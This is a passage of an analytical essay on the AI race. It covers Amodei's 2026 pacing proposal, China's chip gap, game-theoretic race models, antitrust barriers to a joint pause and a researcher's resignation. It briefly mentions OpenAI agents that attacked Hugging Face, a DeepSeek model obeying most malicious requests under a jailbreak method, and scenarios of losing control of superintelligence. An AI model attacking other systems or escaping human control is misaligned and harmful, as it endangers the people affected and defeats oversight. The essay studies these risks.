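To prevent domination, Amodei wanted the United States to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines that make them. To prevent misuse and misalignment, he wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, and he wrote that the tests would have to be global and have the Chinese government's support. He thought limited cooperation with China was possible, at least against biological weapons, because China has its own reasons to prevent them.

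The fear of domination has better evidence behind it, because a government's record of repression is easier to check than a company's promise of care. This fear also doesn't depend on Chinese engineers being careless. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI may remove this need. In Xinjiang, the state already combines facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. The Chinese army has bought commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

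Anthropic cites tests and disclosures to argue that Chinese labs are more careless about safety. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When an American government center tried a common method of getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. These differences are large, but they concern misuse and are weak evidence of which country's developers would keep control of a superintelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, an American company. Anthropic also expects close competition to make companies in both countries release models with less testing, so some of the carelessness it fears would come from the race rather than the type of government.

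### How far behind China is

The argument requires China to be close enough to take the lead if the democracies slow down. It is very close by one measure, Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Hindustan Times. Anthropic estimated in May that American systems were at least several months ahead, and called such estimates uncertain. Both can be right, because a gap in test scores can't be converted into months. If both models can answer most of the questions, a small difference in score may hide a large one on the hardest work. Neither figure reflects the acceleration that Amodei dates to the summer of 2026.

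The gap is much wider in computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis that expected Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, to produce 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Feith (2026) told a Senate committee in June that China's best chips were falling further behind, in significant part because of export controls. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that the problem had never been money but bans on chip shipments. Two years later, the developer Zhipu said that it had trained its GLM-5.2 model entirely on Huawei chips. That is evidence that Chinese chips can train a capable model, but not that China can make enough of them to overtake.

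Anthropic says the gap in models is small because Chinese companies get around the controls. Some smuggle chips, and others rent them in foreign data centers, which is legal because American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. They also use distillation, which means collecting a stronger model's answers in bulk and training their own models on them. Anthropic says Chinese labs do this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. China's government replies that distillation is common practice in the industry and accuses Washington of a double standard, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026). Anthropic is not neutral, since it sells the models it says others are copying, but OpenAI and Google have made the same complaint.

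If Anthropic is right about all this, Amodei's warning on CNN becomes less urgent. He wrote in July that China cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips, and that distillation can bring it within a few months of the frontier but not level with it. In that case, China can take the lead only if chip policy fails, and a modest slowdown would not be enough to let it do so. Developers who depend on copying would also have less to copy if the leaders slowed down. *America First* raises the possibility that the United States could pace AI alone, as the only country able to produce a frontier model. Amodei does not go that far. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he accepts that the size of the American lead limits how much the democracies can slow down.

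### Whether China is racing

A country can be close behind without trying to win. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, or Chinese officials talking or acting, at least in public, as if they meant to get there first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of such a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They worry that China may start racing if it comes to believe the story.

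Anthropic reads China's conduct differently. It points to tens of billions of dollars of state money for AI and chips, military purchases, and a national program called AI+ that promotes AI throughout the economy. A government with no interest in superintelligence might do all of this to get more use out of ordinary AI, but it might not need superintelligence to automate repression. Rendall and colleagues' evidence therefore weakens the case for hurrying more than it weakens the fear of what China would do with a lead. Their evidence also concerns public behavior, but Amodei has written that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret.

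Chinese officials and state media responded with hostility to Amodei's September essay. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reports that the Foreign Ministry called his warning fearmongering. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. A Global Times editorial accused him of wanting to strangle Chinese AI before negotiating a slowdown. Three days later, the newspaper quoted Chinese experts who saw no real conflict between Americans who wanted to slow down and those who didn't, since both meant to contain China (Qi, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, 2026).

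A government that wants American chips would say such things whatever its laboratories were doing, so they are weak evidence about whether China is racing and better evidence of how the Chinese government sees chip controls. The editorial's account is hostile but has some basis, because Anthropic had written in May that talks with China go best when the United States has a large lead. The editorial also warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. The two governments had planned to discuss the safety of frontier AI in mid-September, shortly before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping.

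### What a race between states could cost

Rendall and colleagues accept that China might misuse a lead in AI, but think that racing to stop it from gaining one could cause something worse. The United States might lose the race, or the race might start a war or end with neither country in control of the AI it had built.

A war could start because military AI shortens the time leaders have to decide in a crisis. It could also start through miscalculation, with both sides expecting to win, because a government can count its rival's missiles but not its AI capability. If one country's AI began to improve itself very quickly, the other might attack before it lost the ability to resist. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, where the United States and China already risk a conflict. Rendall and colleagues doubt some of this themselves, because politicians may dismiss superintelligence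 as science fiction until it exists, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over research that looks harmless.

The danger of losing control comes from the pressure to hurry, which formal models of racing also describe. The problem is harder between states because no authority above them can impose a common rule. A race would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. Officials who thought defeat unacceptable might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Rendall and colleagues quote a comparison of this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

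Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, whom they cite, call this the Manhattan trap. The race is attractive on the assumption that superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power. If that is true, a rival has good reason to go to war to stop it, and the owner has good reason to doubt that it could control the superintelligence. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, raises a similar objection to Amodei's argument, though he agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. He asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes strong enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

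Victory could also concentrate power at home. Rendall and colleagues mention in passing that an American monopoly might empower an American dictator. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that in January Amodei called domestic mass surveillance and propaganda with AI entirely illegitimate and asked for new laws against them. He also told CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, that one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could, and that he would prefer joint oversight by several elected governments. These safeguards are sensible, but proposing them somewhat weakens the original argument, which assumes that a lead for democratic states will benefit democracy. A lasting technical advantage would outlive whichever government first held it.

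### Keeping a lead while slowing down

The standard reply to these objections is that a country far enough ahead does not have to hurry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should build a healthy lead so that it could "cash in" part of that lead for extra work on alignment. Under Amodei's similar plan, export controls would hold China back, and the companies would use some of the time gained to work on safety.

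The export controls predate the plan. According to CNAS (2025), an American think tank, restrictions on chipmaking equipment for China date from 2019. Controls on AI chips followed in 2022, and the government tightened them in each of the next three years. Early in 2025, Amodei argued that the success of DeepSeek's cheap models made the controls more important, because the controls keep democracies at the forefront. In its May paper, Anthropic estimated that closing loopholes in the controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

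Some invented figures illustrate what chip controls contribute. Suppose that at full speed there is a 20 percent chance that everyone loses control of AI. If people keep control, there is a 10 percent chance that China takes the lead, and a 50 percent chance that a Chinese lead ends in lasting domination. Slowing down cuts the risk of losing control to 10 percent, but without chip controls it also raises the chance of a Chinese lead to 40 percent.

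| Policy | Chance of either catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 20% + 80% × 10% × 50% = 24% |
| Slower, without chip controls | 10% + 90% × 40% × 50% = 28% |
| Slower, with chip controls | 10% + 90% × 10% × 50% = 14.5% |

On these figures, a slowdown alone increases the risk of catastrophe, and a slowdown with controls is the best of the three options. But the result depends heavily on whether a Chinese lead would end in domination, and Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts that it would more than he demonstrates it. If the chance of domination is 20 percent instead of 50, even a slowdown without controls reduces the risk of catastrophe, to about 17 percent from 22. The calculation treats the two catastrophes as equally bad and leaves out abuse of power by the United States.

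Critics doubt that the controls would work for long enough. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Anthropic answers that finding better algorithms itself takes a lot of computing power, so the country with more chips will find more of these algorithms. That is a good reason to expect the lead to last for a few years, but not indefinitely. The controls could also make China less willing to join the global testing that Amodei wants, and more determined to catch up, if it saw them as an attempt to hold it back permanently.

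A more immediate problem is that somebody has to decide to give up part of the lead. Aschenbrenner assumed that the American government would want to. Trump has rejected calls to slow down, and his administration has loosened export controls by letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers with a 25 percent surcharge. It still bans exports of the newer Blackwell chips, and an official told Congress in July that the H200 shipments were trivially small. Even so, Amodei's plan needs a government that will guard the lead closely and later give up part of it, and the current administration leans against doing either.

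No lead would be long enough for democracies to halt AI development indefinitely. When CBS News asked Amodei whether the United States should slow down if China would not, he called it "the toughest dilemma". He sees the nuclear arms agreements with the Soviet Union as a model for an eventual speed limit on AI. He said he did not know if such a limit was possible, "but we should try".

### The Manhattan Project

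People on both sides of the dispute cite the American effort to build an atomic bomb. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, has used the same comparison to warn that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

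The project began with an argument much like Amodei's. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, was reluctant to work on such a weapon but reasoned that only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. He joined the laboratory at Los Alamos in early 1944. By the end of that year he had learned that the Germans had abandoned their attempt, and he left. Almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the project tested its first bomb in July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August.

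Rotblat later wrote that most of those he asked had stayed out of scientific curiosity. Others hoped to shorten the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Fear of a rival had been a good reason to start, but by the time it disappeared the scientists had other reasons to continue. Similarly, OpenAI's founders set out to beat Google, and the company did not stop when its leaders began to worry about other rivals instead. The argument about China would be easier to trust if the people who make it said in advance what evidence about Chinese AI would lead them to slow down.

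AI development differs from the Manhattan Project in one way that supports the case for democracies building first. The fear of a rival faded in 1944 because Germany turned out to be nowhere near a bomb. Chinese developers, however, have released strong models that anyone can test, so the fear of a rival persists today.

Other differences between the bomb and AI favor the critics. Rotblat's reasoning depended on deterrence, and a bomb can deter because it does nothing until someone uses it. An AI system that its builders can't control doesn't deter anyone, and building a second one adds to the danger. Los Alamos also had a single customer, the U.S. government, which could have ordered it to close. AI companies have customers all over the world, most of whom would keep buying even if China stopped developing AI.

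Rendall and colleagues find a more hopeful precedent in the Cold War. The United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon, because neither side gained if the other lost control of its bombs. They think countries could share alignment methods for the same reason. The parallel is imperfect because better alignment makes a model more useful, including to a repressive government, while a lock on a warhead does not make the warhead more powerful.

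## The objection that joining the race makes it more dangerous

A careful developer can make the world less safe if its entry makes its rivals hurry. This worry predates OpenAI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models it mathematically, with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI.

### A model of the race

Each team in the model has a randomly assigned capability and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and only its safety level then affects the outcome. If it chose 0.8, its AI has an 80 percent chance of working and a 20 percent chance of causing a disaster.

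A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" toward the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

If a team trims its safety a little, it is more likely to win, but its AI is more dangerous if it does. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. Say there are n teams, and their capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and µ. A team that lowers its safety from s by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. The cost is ε multiplied by 1/n, the chance that the team would have won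 anyway. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives the safety that every team chooses, and the risk follows:

Safety = µ ÷ (e × n)

Risk of disaster = 1 − µ ÷ (e × n)

If µ is at least as large as e × n, every team chooses complete safety and the risk is zero.

µ measures how much capability counts compared with dropping precautions. When µ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top. At this value, two teams with an enmity of 1 produce a 50 percent risk of disaster, and a third team raises the risk to 67 percent.

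Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know more. With µ at 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

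The teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capability, because a team that knows it is weak will take more risks. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader only has to consider the team in second place, and its safety equals its lead divided by its enmity. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety of 0.6 if its enmity is 0.5, but only 0.3 if its enmity is 1. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought that developers knew almost nothing about their own capability, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Companies now publish test scores and sell models that their rivals can examine, so the case where capabilities are known is probably closer to the present.

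Extra teams usually add to the risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability strongly affects who wins. In that case, only weak teams gamble with safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams compete.

The model is seriously limited as a guide to the "right people" argument because none of its teams is careful by nature. A newcomer faces the same incentives as the other teams and takes the same precautions. Amodei could fairly reply that this assumes the answer to the question in dispute. The model also assumes that only the first system matters, and its percentages aren't estimates of any real risk.

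### What distrust does to a careful team

The model's result on enmity applies more directly. Enmity is how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be, even if the rival's AI works perfectly. OpenAI's founders felt strong enmity in this sense when they worried that Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", and so does anyone who thinks a Chinese lead would mean permanent repression. In the model, a team with such a belief cuts its own safety, whether or not the belief is true. A company that teaches its staff that the wrong people must not win could therefore become more dangerous itself.

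Fear of a rival's carelessness can have the same effect, though the model leaves it out. Suppose that a developer's own AI has a 90 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70 percent chance. The developer has a 40 percent chance of being first, so the total risk is 22 percent. It now cuts five points off its own safety, which raises its chance of being first to 60 percent:

0.6 × 15% + 0.4 × 30% = 21%

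The total has fallen, so the developer can honestly say that hurrying made the world safer. But if the rival also thinks of itself as the careful one, it will cut five points too, and the chances of being first will go back to what they were:

0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 35% = 27%

Neither developer in this example is greedy or indifferent to the danger, and the careful one really is more careful.

### When rivals can cooperate

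In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, describe this as a collective action problem. They argue that most AI companies would prefer everyone to be careful, but none wants to be the only careful one. In other industries, customers, courts and regulators push companies toward safety. They think this pressure is weaker in AI, partly because customers can't judge how safe a complicated model is, and partly because much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it.

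They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- The companies trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company that cooperates alone doesn't lose much.
- A company that cheats doesn't gain much.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

The last condition clearly holds in 2026, at least according to executives who say that AI could kill everyone. The third and fourth look much worse if a few months' lead could be decisive. Trust is also poor, and the "right people" argument doesn't help, since a company founded on the belief that its rivals are careless implies that it doesn't trust them.

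Askell and colleagues said they were analyzing a pessimistic case. They assumed that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which it doesn't in many industries. Later entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. A race may also have no finish line, with companies competing for years to stay ahead. In such a race, a leader that is far ahead has less reason to trade safety for speed. This is one of the better arguments for wanting a careful developer to be far ahead, but it doesn't apply to one that is only slightly ahead.

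They suggested four remedies: correcting mistaken beliefs about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening more of the work to outside oversight, and rewarding companies that keep to high standards. They also warned that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can become self-fulfilling. Telling companies that they are in a race can probably become self-fulfilling too.

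### An experiment with human players

These models describe what perfectly calculating teams would do. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested real people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026). Participants played in pairs and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. The unsafe choice also paid more immediately, but it raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or tied the race. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round, so nobody knew when it would stop. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people.

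The data did not support the main predictions the experimenters had registered in advance. Participants who risked a 90 percent chance of a setback chose unsafe development about as often as those who risked a 60 percent chance. A separate measure of how much risk participants liked to take didn't predict their choices either.

The more interesting results come from exploratory analyses that the experimenters ran afterward. These deserve less confidence, because searching a dataset for patterns can turn up some by chance. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. If the opponent had just played unsafe, the odds that a participant would do so were about 1.8 times as high (a regression coefficient of 0.607, p = 0.002), which would raise a 50 percent chance of playing unsafe to about 65 percent.

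The evidence for an effect of falling behind is weaker, and the paper's title overstates it. When both players had just played safe, each step by which a participant trailed raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among participants who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction.

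A game like this can show that people take risks because an opponent does, even if they have no special taste for risk. It can't show how strongly a company with billions of dollars at stake, a board and lawyers would respond. In the game, a player's unsafe choices also endangered only that player, whereas an AI developer may think that a careless rival will put everyone at risk whatever the developer does. That makes racing more tempting.

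The finding about opponents partly supports Amodei. Participants were more likely to switch to safe play if their opponent had just played safe, as his race to the top requires. But they were responding to an opponent's clear choice between two options, and companies see much less of one another's safety work.

### How much extra speed cancels the benefit

The earlier example of a careful newcomer, whose entry cut the total risk from 30 to 24 percent, assumed that its arrival didn't affect how fast anyone worked. Suppose instead that the extra competition shortens the time available for safety work and raises every developer's risk by a quarter. The newcomer's risk goes from 15 to 18.75 percent and its rivals' from 30 to 37.5 percent:

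0.4 × 18.75% + 0.6 × 37.5% = 30%

The total is back where it started, and any further acceleration makes the newcomer's entry harmful.

The break-even point depends on how likely the newcomer is to be first. If it is half as dangerous as its rivals but has only a 10 percent chance of being first, its entry does net harm once it raises everyone's risk by about 5 percent. If its chance is 60 percent, the threshold is about 43 percent. A careful developer that is unlikely to win can therefore raise the risk only slightly before its entry does net harm, unless it also makes its rivals safer. This gives it a reason to try harder to win, which might make the others hurry.

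Nobody has measured how much risk a month of acceleration adds, but Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If the risk fell at a steady rate and halved over two extra years, bringing powerful AI forward by about eight months would raise it by a quarter, enough to cancel the benefit in the example. If the risk halved over one extra year, four months would be enough.

Amodei would probably reply that some months matter more than others, since he thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. If Anthropic's early work brought forward the first informative models and the first dangerous ones by the same amount, alignment researchers lost little, although lawmakers lost time to prepare. But his reasoning also implies that speeding up development between those two points takes useful time away from alignment researchers, and he thinks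 the industry is in that period now.

### Whether safety-minded researchers sped up the field

People who worried about safety made several of the advances that turned AI into a large industry. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Shane Legg, published a method of training AI systems from human feedback. They meant it as safety research, and it later became a key part of ChatGPT. In 2020 Amodei and other future founders of Anthropic, then at OpenAI, helped show that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. The same year they helped build GPT-3, which was far larger than its predecessors. Their results gave other companies a reason to spend more. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public four months later.

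The usual reply, which has some force, is that others would have done all this soon anyway. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind all these models, in 2017. Computing power was getting cheaper, and making a model larger is not an obscure idea. Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model in spring 2022 also supports the reply. It may have delayed the boom in chatbots, but it didn't prevent it, because OpenAI released ChatGPT about half a year later.

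However, OpenAI started the boom, and its founders had used the "right people" argument themselves. Google had announced a conversational model called LaMDA in 2021 but had not opened it to the general public. It might have done so within months, or it might have waited years to protect its profitable search business. "Others would have done it" is therefore a weak answer for safety-minded researchers as a group, because many of the "others" were safety-minded too.

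The objection also depends on how much joining the race speeds up development. If a year's extra work would halve the risk, losing six months is more than enough to wipe out the benefit in the example. A defender of the argument needs to show that the acceleration was very short, that it came when extra time was of little use, or that these companies made their rivals much safer.

### Why companies rarely slow down alone

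Amodei and many of his critics now agree that the remedy is for developers to slow down together. A company that slows down alone gives up its lead and barely slows the field. Felstead (2026) reports in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that Anthropic has said pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without giving the world a better way to decide what to do. Anthropic has also said that it would expect to slow down or pause if the other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Felstead thinks the 2023 open letter calling for a pause failed because no company could be confident that the others would follow. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no company paused.

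Companies have since slowed down on their own, but only by weeks. OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for a little over two weeks in 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, while smaller research projects continued. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is also testing a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research to make the next one more capable.

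Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The post accepts that some delay probably occurred, because Anthropic had disclosed one in its stock market prospectus, where false statements carry legal risk. The same prospectus warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Rivals have little reason to slow down in return for a delay they can't check.

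Verifying that a rival has paused would solve only part of the problem. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, describes a model, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, of a race between two players. In one outcome, both players would rather pause but each fears being the only one to do so, and verification helps. In another, the leader pauses and the player behind sprints to overtake it. Proof that the leader has stopped doesn't help in that case, and may even encourage the sprint. The model suggests that the player behind will stop only when it comes to fear a catastrophe more.

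### Amodei's plan and his rivals' answers

Amodei's September plan has three steps, which he says need not happen strictly in order. First, each frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators to check whether it kept its safety commitments. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with help from their governments, on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

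For the last step, Amodei describes several possible agreements, from easier to harder. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and a still harder one would limit how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei argues that a country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

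The New Indian Express doubts that anyone could enforce such a limit. Cold War treaties capped missiles, which satellites can count, and the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't reliably detect them. A data center where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside could tell the difference, which is a good reason to begin with them, but it is hard to imagine the United States and China admitting each other's evaluators.

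Altman agreed on the day the essay appeared, called the evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would admit them too. Musk and Hassabis soon backed a slower pace as well. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors and wanted mechanisms "to make this more than just talk", but added that a handful of companies must not control the technology. On September 29 the leading developers signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

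Agreement was easy before anyone proposed specific numbers. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that by November 30 the leaders were making different proposals. A company could satisfy one of these while violating another. Amodei asked for a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and suggested that the government be able to block training. Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with developers proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

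*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei rejects a pause, and Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants him to say whether he would still oppose one that included every relevant country and company. Amodei's answer would show how much of his objection depends on rivals not stopping.

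### The antitrust obstacle

Even companies that trusted one another might break the law by slowing down together. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms. But they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering any justification, and Felstead warns that a joint pause looks like such an agreement.

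The legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies arrange it. If each company decides for itself to pause, there is no agreement and little risk. If each signs a separate contract with a common auditor, who tests the models and triggers the pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend than a formal pact but still risky. A formal pact among the companies carries the most risk. The features that would make a pact work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also prove that an illegal agreement existed.

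A safety defense might not succeed under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would mostly affect people who aren't party to any transaction. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

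Amodei anticipated some antitrust concerns and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations, as CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption before starting work. On September 18, six days after the essay, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (now the name of Musk's AI company). They say the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products.

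The complaint relies almost entirely on the executives' public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint calls the agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The complaint treats Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence of intent. It does not allege that their fears about safety are fake. Whatever its merits, the suit gives executives a reason to say less to one another, and to the public, about slowing down.

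Lawyers and commentators disagree about whether AI companies need an antitrust exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The Trump administration also criticized the request. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption, well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Felstead opposes any general exemption but would support a limited one, with conditions to stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

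These positions are closer than they seem, because "coordination" covers very different activities. Under existing law, companies can probably share alignment methods and give evaluators access to their models. An agreement on how fast to improve their models is the one that would slow the race, but it carries far more legal risk.

A statute would avoid the problem, since companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring. It would also bind developers who refuse to cooperate, which is why Amodei called regulation the most effective way to pace AI, as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Congress had passed no such law by early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the administration met on December 3 with companies that had signed the White House accord and set some deadlines. The companies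 agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a board committee to review their compliance by January 31, 2027. None of the milestones CNA reports limits how fast the companies may improve their models.

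## The objection that building is a gamble no developer can make safe

A slower race would give developers more time for safety work, but that time helps only if they can learn how to make superintelligence safe. Some of the people doing this work doubt that developers are on course to do so. On September 8, 2026, four days before Amodei published his call for pacing, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives".

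The word "gambling" suggests that it makes no difference who builds superintelligence, just as a careful roulette player has the same odds as a careless one.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a vast body of text. He had worked mostly at OpenAI, and for the last four months at Anthropic. In his resignation thread, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who choose sensible-sounding words for the press admit in private that they are afraid.

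He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not absorbed how much is at stake. People at Anthropic have, he wrote, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves" (quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*). That is a fair statement of the "right people" argument, which he rejects. He called acting on it a "hubristic gamble" and said no private company was entitled to start one.

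His charge was narrower than many of the headlines. He thought each company's safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, but, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he did not call it fake. He told Axios, in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pressing on. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts much the same effect from enmity between teams.

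Several journalists were unimpressed. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that Coxon offered no proof, no documents and no example of leaders ignoring a warning. That criticism is fair, since the thread revealed no misconduct and an outsider can't estimate from it how large the danger is. Forlini's other complaint, that Coxon didn't tell people what to do about the danger, is less fair. According to Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon thought the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements between American companies more achievable, and that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

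Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, when the company was preparing to sell stock at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which he criticized just as publicly. Giving up those Anthropic shares is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but not that he was right.

### Hubinger's reply

Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He personally put the chance of this happening within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, "but we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for ...", and that the company was not clearly on track to have one.

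In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, Nolan (2026) also reports the views of Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team. Marks wrote that developers have no reliable way to align AI, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", and that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

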